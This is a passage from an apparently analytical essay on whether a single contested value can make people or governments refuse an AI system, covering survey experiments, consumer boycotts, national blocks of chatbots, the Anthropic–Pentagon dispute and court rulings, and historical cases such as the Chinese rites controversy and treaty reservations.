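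Overall, privacy mattered most and solidarity least, but the difference was small. The estimates imply that people choosing between two otherwise identical systems, one offering privacy and the other solidarity, would pick the one offering privacy about 56% of the time. In Australia the figure would be 60%, and in China 52%. The Chinese participants came from a different survey company, which may account for some of that gap.

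People fell into four groups when sorted statistically by their pattern of choices. The last column below shows each group's estimate for its favourite principle as a probability, again with solidarity as the alternative.

| Group | Share of participants | Favourite principle | Chance of choosing the system that has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-conscious | 8% | Avoiding harm | 89% |
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy | 83% |
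| Balanced moderates | 32% | Fairness | 64% |
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Responsibility | 52% |

The safety-conscious group comes closest to a veto, but even its members would pick the other system about one time in nine. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the disengaged half may trust regulators to look after ethics. Some of them may simply have clicked through a long online survey without reading it, which would produce the same near-random choices.

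Neither experiment found a feature that ruled out a system on its own, but neither was well suited to finding one. Zou left the "neither" answers out of her estimate. Carroll and colleagues offered no such option and set no prices, so their participants could not refuse outright or trade a principle for money. They described systems as "designed to be fair" but never as unfair, and people may react far more strongly to a violated principle than to a missing one. The principles they tested were also not contested, since hardly anyone opposes privacy or fairness as such.

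### Beer, coffee and chatbots

Some boycotts outside AI have done much more damage than QuitGPT. In April 2023 Anheuser-Busch InBev, which brews Bud Light, sent a personalised can of the beer to Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. She posted about it, and conservatives called for a boycott. The company reported that its US revenue fell 10.5% year on year in the second quarter of 2023, mainly because of Bud Light. In the first quarter of 2024, US revenue was still 9.1% lower than in the same quarter of 2023, before the boycott began. These figures cover all the company's American brands, so Bud Light itself did considerably worse.

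In Malaysia and Indonesia, many Muslims stopped buying from American chains after the war in Gaza began in October 2023, because they associated the chains with support for Israel. Berjaya Food, which runs Starbucks in Malaysia, reported that its revenue in the last three months of 2023 was 38% lower than a year earlier, and blamed the boycott. The company that runs KFC in Indonesia said its revenue fell about 18% in 2024, partly because of the crisis in the Middle East and partly because of a slow recovery from the pandemic.

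The usual explanation for a successful boycott is that customers could easily switch. In The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT*, an essay supporting the campaign, the historian Rutger Bregman argues that the great boycotts worked because anyone could buy a different coffee or beer. A Bud Light drinker could pick up another light beer from the same shelf at a similar price, and Malaysians had plenty of local cafés. MediaPost is more sceptical about AI boycotts, arguing that most consumers don't understand what they are buying and have nowhere else to go.

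The second half of that objection is too strong. Claude and Gemini both have free versions, and Alberto reports that one in five users of AI chatbots has more than one on their phone. If having substitutes were enough, QuitGPT should have done better than it did. Substitutes make it easier to leave, but people also need a reason to stay away after the news coverage fades.

A boycott may be easier to sustain when other people can see who breaks it. A man who orders a Bud Light in a bar full of conservatives makes a statement even if he doesn't mean to, and so does a Malaysian student who carries a Starbucks cup into a lecture. Their friends can enforce the boycott with a disapproving look. Hardly anyone sees which chatbot a person uses at home, so a boycotter can quietly return to ChatGPT without facing disapproval.

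Group identity matters as well as visibility. The Malaysian and Indonesian boycotts expressed solidarity with fellow Muslims, and the one against Bud Light let conservatives show which side they were on. A QuitGPT spokesperson told The New Arab that the campaign had "strong parallels" with the movement to boycott Israel. But ChatGPT's users have no common religion or politics, and a demand that OpenAI's executives stop giving money to Republicans means little to most people outside the United States. Many people who hold a value sacred see compromise as betrayal partly because they are loyal to a community, and that loyalty could keep a boycott going long after the original offence. These explanations fit the cases, but three boycotts are too few to establish which factor matters most.

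A boycott over religion or sexuality would have some advantages that QuitGPT lacked. Mosques, churches and family groups could organise it, and members could share screenshots of an offensive answer. But boycotters would have more trouble finding a substitute. QuitGPT's supporters could move to Claude because Anthropic had publicly taken the opposite position from OpenAI. If a conservative Muslim left ChatGPT over its acceptance of homosexuality, most of the alternatives, including several Chinese ones, also tend to accept it.

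## When do governments block an AI system, and what makes them relent?

A government can cut off a whole country's access to a chatbot with one order, while a boycott needs many people to join it. The table covers seven public disputes in which officials blocked a chatbot, threatened its developer or refused to buy from it. In the American case, the government acted mainly as a customer.

| Case | Value at stake | Trigger | Legal instrument | Scope | Duration | Concession |
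|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Privacy, child protection | A data leak and training on personal data | Order from the data protection authority | Whole service | 4 weeks | Privacy notices, an opt-out from training, an age check |
| India and Gemini, 2024 | Respect for the prime minister | An answer linking Modi with fascism | Warning under internet rules | No block | None | A corrected answer and, according to a minister, an apology |
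| Turkey and Grok, 2025 | Respect for Erdogan, Ataturk and religion | Insulting replies on X | Court order under laws against such insults | About 50 posts | Open-ended | Unclear |
| Indonesia and Grok, 2026 | Sexual consent, child protection | Sexual deepfakes | Ministry's order | Whole chatbot | 3 weeks | Limits on editing pictures of people |
| Malaysia and Grok, 2026 | Same | Same | Regulator's order | Whole chatbot | 12 days | Same |
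| Philippines and Grok, 2026 | Same | Same | Order from cybercrime officials | Whole chatbot | About 1 week | Same |
| United States and Claude, 2026 | Government control of military AI | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term | Two laws on supply-chain risk | Military systems, and at first all federal agencies | Since February 2026, now only in part | None on the two disputed limits |

Italy acted first, on 30 March 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on that data and did nothing to keep young children from using ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. In April the authority published its conditions for ChatGPT's return, and OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on 28 April.

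India's government got what it wanted from Google without blocking Gemini, the company's AI assistant. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote that the answer broke India's internet rules and parts of its criminal law. Google said that it had fixed the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on politics. The government then told large platforms to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models, but dropped that demand two weeks later. Google also stopped Gemini from answering questions about Indian elections. This may not have been a concession, because Google had announced similar limits for other elections in December 2023.

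Turkey blocked only part of Grok's output. On 9 July 2025, a court in Ankara restricted Grok's replies on X that insulted President Erdogan, the republic's founder Ataturk, and religious values. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* reports that the authorities had identified about 50 posts. The minister responsible said Turkey would ban Grok completely if necessary but would talk to X.

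Grok was still available in Turkey when Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* appeared. xAI said it was removing "inappropriate posts" and had acted against hate speech. This may not have been a concession to Turkey, since Grok had also praised Hitler that week, causing outrage in many countries.

Turkey more often blocks whole domains than individual posts. Global Voices cites a 2023 report that counted at least 197,907 blocked domain names in Turkey, but only 5,641 blocked social media posts. The court could single out Grok's replies because Grok posts them publicly on X, where each has its own address, but hiding 50 posts did not stop Grok from writing more. A private conversation with ChatGPT has no public address, so an official who objects to what ChatGPT says there must either persuade OpenAI to change the model or block the whole service.

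The Southeast Asian blocks of Grok were conditional. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January 2026, Malaysia a day later and the Philippines within the week. X then announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access later that month. Indonesia followed on 1 February but warned that it would block Grok again if the abuse resumed. The blocks may not have been what persuaded X, since authorities in Britain and California had opened investigations in the same week and X may have worried more about those.

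### Blocks that lasted for years

None of the completed blocks in the table lasted longer than 28 days. Two older disputes show how long a government can hold out when the company doesn't give way.

In September 2012 Pakistan blocked YouTube over *Innocence of Muslims*, an American video that mocked Muhammad. Google, which owns YouTube, would not remove the video in Pakistan. The block ended in January 2016, after Google launched a Pakistani version of the site and officials could ask the company to hide material from local viewers.

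In April 2017 Turkey blocked every language edition of Wikipedia because of material linking the Turkish state with jihadist groups in Syria. Wikipedia encrypts its pages, so internet providers could not block single articles. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, refused to remove the material. In December 2019 Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled that the block violated freedom of expression, and access returned the following month. The block had lasted 991 days, about 35 times as long as ChatGPT's absence from Italy.

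The demands differed too, which makes the comparison unfair. A company can add a privacy notice or stop sexual deepfakes without giving up a principle, whereas Wikimedia would have had to let a government edit an encyclopedia. The YouTube dispute is a better test because the same video caused trouble in many countries at once. Google hid it from viewers in India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, and YouTube remained accessible in all four. Saudis and Indonesians surely held Muhammad no less sacred than Pakistanis did, so Google's response seems to have mattered more than the strength of people's objections.

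### Conditions of entry

China sets conditions before a chatbot reaches the public. Since August 2023, developers of public generative AI services have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion, promotes separatism or damages the country's image. If a service could influence public opinion, its developer must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

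A technical standard published in February 2024 describes how to test a model:

| Test questions | Minimum number in the question bank | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| General questions covering the listed risks | 2,000 | Give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time |
| Questions it should refuse | 500 | Refuse at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 500 | Refuse no more than 5% |

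The third group includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid those subjects altogether. The standard also tolerates some bad answers, though a person with a protected value might not. A developer could still get into trouble over a notorious answer after the test.

In July 2025 Donald Trump's order on "woke AI" told American federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that developers should not build in. A developer can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions it gives the model.

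A company that fails to meet Trump's conditions can still sell to every private customer in the United States, while one that fails China's test can't lawfully offer its chatbot to the Chinese public. But the American order could also affect private users, because a developer may find it cheaper to change one model for everybody than to maintain a separate one for the government.

### Bans on DeepSeek

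Many governments have restricted DeepSeek, mostly citing data and security. Australia and Taiwan banned it from official devices or agencies in early 2025, and the Czech Republic banned it from public administration that July. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads in February 2025 over the company's handling of personal data, then allowed them again in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices. When Italy's data protection authority asked about its handling of personal data, DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

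Government bans on DeepSeek are poor evidence of how governments respond to a model's values. The governments' stated worries about data are probably sincere, because they have also restricted other Chinese technology, such as TikTok and Huawei's network equipment, that doesn't answer questions about history. Some officials may also object to DeepSeek's silence about Tiananmen, but they have little reason to say so, because data protection law gives them firmer grounds for a ban.

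### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own models, called Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let these customers do things it forbids ordinary users, such as offensive cyber operations, but its terms still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

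That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, whom the Trump administration calls the Secretary of War, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

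Anthropic's reasons were partly practical and partly moral. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that lawmakers had never anticipated. The company also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and Amodei wrote that it could not agree "in good conscience". He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

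The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not decide how the military uses AI. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026), officials said they did not intend to use AI for either purpose but would not let a company rule out lawful ones. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends that position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, arguing that the armed forces can't be sure of a system if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

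Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also said that Anthropic had expected officials to call it for permission before making an exception to its limits, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that the operation was the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

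Anthropic refused the ultimatum on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and wrote that the government "will not do business with them again!" Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He called the decision final.

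The break between the Pentagon and Anthropic was less final than Michael made it sound. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued on 9 March. Michael said that day that he saw no way for the lawsuit to lead to a settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026).

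OpenAI's agreement makes the quarrel harder to interpret. OpenAI's chief executive said he shared Anthropic's red lines, and the company's revised contract language excluded surveillance of Americans, so the Pentagon could apparently accept such a limit from another supplier. OpenAI may have found wording that left more control with the government, or officials may have trusted OpenAI more than Anthropic.

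### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had invoked two laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the first designation and Trump's order to the agencies. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her as writing that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

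The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April its judges refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court interference with military purchasing during the U.S. war with Iran. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

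| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military purchasing law | A broader law from 2018 on federal supply chains |
| Who can pose a risk | An adversary who might sabotage a system | Any person who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
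| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The rulings can be compatible on risk because the laws define it differently. Lin found that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The appeals judges replied that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber".

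The courts disagreed more sharply about the motive. Hegseth had named his condition three days before he acted, which supports the appeals court's view that the contract term mattered. But a supplier that loses a contract dispute normally loses only the contract, and Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin's finding of retaliation better explains the severity of the punishment. She also noted that officials called the company a danger days after they had threatened to compel it to provide its services as essential.

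Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk a designation. If she is right, a government that refuses one company could change the terms that every other supplier offers.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts the full court will rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of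 War*.

### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon moved to stop using Claude without waiting for the courts, but it could not do so quickly. It was still using Claude to support its bombing of Iran in March, a month after Hegseth's announcement. According to Scientific American, technicians had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could handle classified material.

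By June, Michael put the move at about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. On 31 August the Pentagon announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that Michael said in September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. It also reports that he admitted the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

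Michael, who had an obvious interest in saying so, claimed that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was as productive as four hours on government systems. That official mainly blamed limits on what staff can do with GenAI.mil, such as building agents, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude is the better model.

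Lin's ruling could remove the penalties but could not reverse the move, because she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its own suppliers and Hegseth did not want to be a customer. By contrast, when a court lifts a block on a public website, as happened with Wikipedia in Turkey, it restores the site to people who want to use it.

Other parts of the government became more willing to work with Anthropic. In April the company announced a new model, Mythos, and a project to use it for defensive cybersecurity. Lin's ruling mentions news reports that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, and NASA soon began deploying the model. Amodei also had "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials.

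The release of Mythos came close to being the test for a veto described in the first section. Anthropic offered a more useful model while still defending its two limits in court, and some government agencies came back. The test was imperfect because Lin had already suspended Trump's ban. Cybersecurity work also involved neither of the disputed uses, so these agencies could use Mythos without conceding anything.

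### Why some refusals end

In almost every case, officials told the company how to satisfy them or made it easy to guess. Even Hegseth offered Anthropic a way out before he called his decision final. The governments' refusals were therefore conditional at first, and they lasted when the company would not meet the condition. Wikimedia would not remove its articles, and Anthropic kept its two limits despite evidence, described by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A long refusal may depend as much on a value the company holds sacred as on one the government does.

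Whether substitutes existed mattered most when the government itself used the system. The Pentagon kept using Claude during a war until other models were ready, and Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic's services shows that a government may coerce a supplier it can't easily replace. Turkish readers had no good substitute for Wikipedia either, yet their government kept it blocked for almost three years. The block mostly hurt students and journalists, not the ministers who maintained it.

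A domestic political explanation fits several of the cases, as Mintz's theory about leaders' political losses would suggest. In Turkey and India, the offensive answers were about the leaders themselves. Trump presented Anthropic's limits as a challenge to his authority as commander-in-chief and called the company "radical left" and "woke". The explanation fits Italy less well, because an independent authority made the decision there and the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, criticised it as disproportionate.

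Market size explains less. Google gave way within days in India, where it has a vast number of users, and held out for years in Pakistan. But it also hid the video about Muhammad in Malaysia, which has far fewer people than Pakistan. Google already ran a local version of YouTube in Malaysia and had an established process for legal requests there, which it lacked in Pakistan.

These governments acted over insults to rulers and religion, sexual images, personal data and control of the military. None acted over homosexuality, although it divides national publics more than almost any other moral question in the surveys. Perhaps officials care less about an assistant's views on sexuality than about threats to their own authority. Developers may also have softened the answers that would have provoked officials, or stayed out of the countries most likely to object.

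### Disputes that leave no record

OpenAI has never officially offered ChatGPT in mainland China, Russia or Iran, so no ministry there has had to announce a ban on a legal service. A list of bans therefore leaves out some of the places where a veto is most likely. But not every such absence should be counted as a veto, because sanctions, security worries and the company's own choices also keep American systems out, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason was decisive.

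Quiet concessions are missing from the public record too. If a developer removes jokes about a king before launching in his country, officials there have nothing to complain about publicly. A government can also say what it wants in a private meeting, and neither side has much reason to publish the request.

But the record also omits most of the occasions when governments did nothing. Chatbots answer enormous numbers of questions every day, and some answers must insult a ruler or a prophet without any official noticing or caring. Nobody has counted the offensive answers that drew no response, so the seven disputes can show what governments have done after deciding to act, but not how likely a given answer is to provoke a block.

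## What happened when exported religions, revolutions and treaties met one unacceptable value?

Governments have dealt with chatbots for only a few years, so nobody can know yet whether a country's refusal to accept one would last a generation. The record is longer for missionaries, revolutionaries and diplomats, who have often offered another country a whole package of beliefs or rules, then found that people there hated one part of it. Joining a church that tells converts how to treat their dead is a much bigger commitment than using a chatbot, but these older disputes can still show how a refusal over one value began, what ended it, and what became of the rest of the package.

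### Rites for the dead in China

The Jesuit missionary Matteo Ricci, who entered China in 1583, hoped to convert its scholars and officials. These men honoured their ancestors by bowing, burning incense and setting out food before tablets bearing the ancestors' names, and they held similar ceremonies for Confucius. If the ceremonies were worship, Catholics could not take part, and converts would have to break with their families and often give up their careers. Ricci decided that the ceremonies were mainly civil customs, and most Jesuits after him let converts continue them.

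Dominican and Franciscan friars, who arrived in the 1630s, disagreed and complained to Rome. Church authorities there ruled against the rites in 1645 and in favour of them in 1656, because each side had described the rites differently. The mission grew while the dispute remained unresolved. The Kangxi emperor formally tolerated Christianity in 1692, and China had roughly 200,000 Catholics by about 1700.

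Pope Clement XI ended the ambiguity in 1704 by banning the rites. Kangxi had already told Rome that the rites were civil, and he resented being contradicted by foreigners who read Chinese badly. From 1706 he let missionaries stay only if they promised to follow Ricci's practice. In 1715 Clement ordered them to swear to enforce the ban, so no missionary could honestly satisfy both men. After reading a translation of the 1715 decree, Kangxi wrote that Westerners should stop preaching in China. A papal envoy offered some concessions, such as allowing tablets that carried only the dead person's name, but Pope Benedict XIV cancelled them in 1742 and forbade further debate.

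By then Kangxi's son, the Yongzheng emperor, had banned Christianity throughout the empire. In 1724 he ordered most missionaries out of the provinces but kept those in Beijing who were useful to him as astronomers and painters.

Yongzheng had other reasons to act. One Jesuit, João Mourão, had backed a rival brother for the throne, and Yongzheng later had Mourão executed. He also told the Jesuits that Chinese Christians would listen only to their priests in times of trouble. The quarrel over the rites must have made that fear more believable, since a pope was giving orders to the emperor's subjects. But Yongzheng might have expelled the missionaries even if he had no opinion about ancestor tablets.

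Later events help separate these causes. Rome kept its ban on the rites until 1939, when it accepted that the ceremonies had become civil. Long before that, Britain and France defeated China and obtained treaties, in 1858 and 1860, that let missionaries preach in the interior. The emperor could no longer keep priests out, and the number of Catholics rose to about three million while the ban was still in force.

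Many converts also stayed Catholic without the rites. *Ancestors, Virgins, and Friars* (Menegon, 2009) describes Catholics in Fuan, a county in the south-east, who kept their faith through long periods of persecution. Their priests were Dominicans, the strictest opponents of the rites. China still had around 200,000 Catholics in 1800, although its population had roughly doubled. Because of the dispute, the Church stopped growing and lost its standing with officials, but it kept most of its existing followers.

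### Veils in Soviet Central Asia

The Bolsheviks brought Central Asia a revolution that included equality for women. In Uzbek towns, many women wore a heavy robe and a horsehair screen over the face. Massell (1974) argues in *The Surrogate Proletariat* that the Communist Party had too few industrial workers in the region to support it and hoped to win over Muslim women instead. On 8 March 1927, the Party launched a campaign called the *hujum*, or "assault". Women burned their veils at rallies in Samarkand, Tashkent and other towns.

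The Communist Party expected its members to set an example by unveiling their wives, and it punished some who didn't. The party reported about 90,000 unveilings in Uzbekistan within three months. Most of these women soon covered themselves again, because men insulted, raped and murdered women who had unveiled. Estimates of the number killed by 1929 reach 2,000 or more. The state treated some of these murders as crimes against the revolution and executed the killers, but it could not protect every unveiled woman.

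By 1929 Soviet officials still wanted to end veiling, but they were turning from mass unveilings to slower methods, such as schools, clubs and jobs for women. They repeatedly discussed a law against the veil but never passed one. Few women wore the face veil by the 1960s, and Soviet rule lasted until 1991.

Historians disagree about what the resistance meant. Northrop (2004), in *Veiled Empire*, argues that the campaign itself turned the veil into a symbol of nation and faith, so wearing it became a way to defy outsiders. That would fit the experiments on Iran's nuclear programme, where a recent policy had become sacred to some people who linked it to sovereignty. Kamp (2006), in *The New Woman in Uzbekistan*, puts more weight on conflict among Uzbeks. Some local reformers had wanted women to unveil before the party did, and she interprets the murders largely as men's attempt to keep control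 of women. Each explanation could be true of different villages. But if Northrop is right, a gentler campaign would have met less resistance, whereas Kamp's account implies that men would have fought any serious attempt to free women.

The people who rejected unveiling could kill their neighbours but could not remove the Soviet state, which had an army and faced no rival government. Across the border in Afghanistan, King Amanullah favoured similar reforms but had a much weaker army, and rebels drove him from the throne in January 1929. They also resented his taxes and conscription, so the veil was not the only reason he fell.

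### Saudi Arabia and the Universal Declaration

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, by contrast, was a statement of principles, so no government had to sign it or change a law because of it. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with 8 abstentions and 2 members absent.

Six of the abstentions came from communist governments, which objected mainly that the text intruded on state sovereignty. South Africa, which was beginning to introduce apartheid, objected to the articles on equality. Saudi Arabia was the only country to abstain mainly over religion and the family.

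Saudi Arabia's delegate, Jamil Baroody, opposed two articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 16 gave men and women equal rights in marriage and the right to marry regardless of religion, but Islamic law as Saudi judges applied it did not allow a Muslim woman to marry a non-Muslim. Article 18 included the freedom to change one's religion. Baroody argued that the drafters had relied on Western standards and that missionaries had often prepared the way for political intervention. The Yongzheng Emperor had feared much the same of missionaries in China. The other delegates rejected Baroody's amendments, and Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote on the Declaration but remained in the United Nations.

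Islam alone doesn't explain the abstention. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafarullah Khan, cited the Quran to support the right to change religion. Egypt had doubts about the same two articles but voted for the declaration, as did Iran, Iraq, Syria, Turkey and Afghanistan. Baroody was a Christian from Lebanon, and his complaints about missionaries may have come as much from colonial history as from Saudi doctrine.

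Governments had the same argument again when they turned the declaration into binding law. In the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the Assembly adopted in 1966, negotiators dropped the word "change" and instead protected the freedom "to have or to adopt" a religion of one's choice. A person can hardly adopt a new religion without changing the old one, so the concession was mostly verbal. Most Muslim-majority countries eventually joined the covenant, but Saudi Arabia did not.

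### Joining a treaty with exceptions

A state can join a treaty without accepting all of it by making a *reservation*, a formal statement that it does not accept a named part. Governments have entered many reservations to the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1979. By 2025 the convention had 189 parties, nearly every country in the world.

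Roughly 60 parties to the convention on discrimination against women have kept reservations or similar declarations. Many concern only Article 29, which would let another state take them to the International Court of Justice, and the convention expressly allows states to opt out of that. Others limit central duties. More than 20 countries have limited Article 16, on equality in marriage and the family, and more than ten have limited Article 2, the basic duty to end discrimination. Saudi Arabia made one of the broadest reservations when it joined in 2000, declaring that it would not observe any term that conflicted with Islamic law. Countries without Muslim majorities also set limits. India said it would not interfere in the family customs of religious communities without their consent, and Britain exempted the succession to its throne.

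Under Article 28, states may not enter reservations that defeat the convention's purpose, but no court reviews reservations automatically. Several European governments objected to the Saudi reservation but still accepted Saudi Arabia as a party. The members put wide membership ahead of agreement on the most disputed articles.

For a long time, these exceptions left the convention with almost no effect in Saudi Arabia. Women there could not legally drive until 2018, eighteen years after the country joined. But unlike countries that had stayed out, Saudi Arabia had to report to the convention's expert committee, which pressed the government in 2008 over the rule that women needed a male guardian's permission for much of ordinary life.

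Some reservations were also temporary. Morocco reformed its family law in 2004 and withdrew its reservation to Article 16 in 2011. Tunisia notified the UN in 2014 that it was withdrawing its specific reservations, though it kept a general declaration about Islam. The convention was not the only cause of these decisions, since domestic campaigners and political change strongly influenced both.

Statistical studies find that the convention has had a modest positive effect. Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, found that countries that ratified it tended to improve girls' access to school and women's access to family planning, especially where politics was open enough for campaigners to use it. But an average across all members could hide a lack of progress in the countries with the broadest reservations. A long list of reservations isn't always a sign of bad faith, though. Neumayer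 (2007), in *Qualified Ratification*, found that liberal democracies entered more reservations to human rights treaties than other states did, perhaps because they expected to have to obey the rest.

Some countries stayed out of the convention even though it allowed reservations. In 2003 Iran's parliament voted to join with a reservation protecting Islamic law, but the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists that reviews legislation, rejected the bill as contrary to Islam. The United States signed the convention in 1980, and a Senate committee twice approved it with reservations, but the full Senate never voted on it.

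### One word in the Istanbul Convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, took a stricter approach in the Istanbul Convention, its 2011 treaty against domestic violence and violence against women. States that join may enter reservations to only a few technical provisions, and the definition of "gender" is not among them. Article 3 defines gender as the social roles and behaviour that a society considers appropriate for women and men, and Article 4 lists gender identity among the grounds on which states may not discriminate when they protect victims.

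Most governments accepted these terms. In *Promoting the Istanbul Convention and improving its implementation*, a report for the Council's parliamentary assembly, Gurmai (2026) counts 38 member states and the European Union as parties. Six more states have signed but not ratified, Azerbaijan has done neither, and Turkey has left. Gurmai blames organised disinformation for much of the opposition. Some claims about the convention were false, such as Bulgarian politicians' warning that it would bring in same-sex marriage, which it does not mention. But the convention does refer to gender identity, and a person could read the text correctly and still object to it.

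In Bulgaria, translation worsened the quarrel over the Istanbul Convention. Smilova's *Promoting 'Gender Ideology'* (2018) reports that the unofficial Bulgarian version translated both "sex" and "gender" with the word for "sex", except in Article 4, where "gender" became "social sex". This set off speculation that the convention recognised a third sex. Nationalist parties in the government, the opposition Socialists, the president and the Orthodox Church all opposed ratification. The government withdrew its bill in early 2018, and 75 members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court for a ruling.

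On 27 July the court held by eight votes to four that the convention was unconstitutional. The majority argued that "gender" was too unclear a concept for Bulgarian law and went beyond protecting women. They wrote that blurring the border between the sexes would make it impossible to fight violence against women. Smilova points out that the judges could have asked for an official translation that distinguished "sex" from "gender". Even with one, they would probably still have objected to gender identity.

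The politicians may have cared more about political advantage than about values. Verfassungsblog's *Bulgaria’s Constitutional Troubles with the Istanbul Convention* (2018) suggests that the ruling party, GERB, welcomed a debate that distracted from corruption and pressure on judges, and that the Socialists hoped to win votes by campaigning on family values. GERB also depended on three far-right coalition partners. These motives could explain why politicians took up the issue, but not why it was so effective with the public. In a 2017 survey, 81% of Bulgarians had agreed that a woman's role was to look after the home and family.

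Bulgaria's veto was better at keeping out the treaty and the disputed word than at keeping out the rules about violence. As Gurmai describes, the European Union joined the convention in 2023 and in 2024 adopted its own law on violence against women, which applies in Bulgaria. The European Court of Human Rights also draws on the convention's standards when it decides cases against any Council of Europe member.

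In 2012, Turkey became the first country to ratify the Istanbul Convention, without reservations and after a unanimous vote in parliament, according to IGG's *Turkey’s withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention on violence against women*. President Erdogan, who was prime minister when Turkey ratified it, withdrew the country by decree in March 2021. Türkiye's Directorate of Communications claimed in its *Statement regarding Türkiye’s withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention* that people "attempting to normalize homosexuality" had hijacked the convention. The Directorate added that Turkey would keep its domestic law on violence against women and remain a member of CEDAW.

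The convention's text had not changed in those nine years, so the text alone can't explain why Turkey left. *Fears Over Turkey's Looming Exit from Istanbul Convention* reports one rival explanation, that Erdogan's party wanted an electoral alliance with Saadet, a small Islamist party. Opponents argued that a president could not cancel a treaty that parliament had approved. But Turkey's highest administrative court found the withdrawal lawful, according to Duvar English's *Top Turkish court finds withdrawal from Istanbul Convention 'lawful'*. Erdogan therefore didn't need a majority in parliament, which made leaving much easier for him than it has been for politicians in Latvia.

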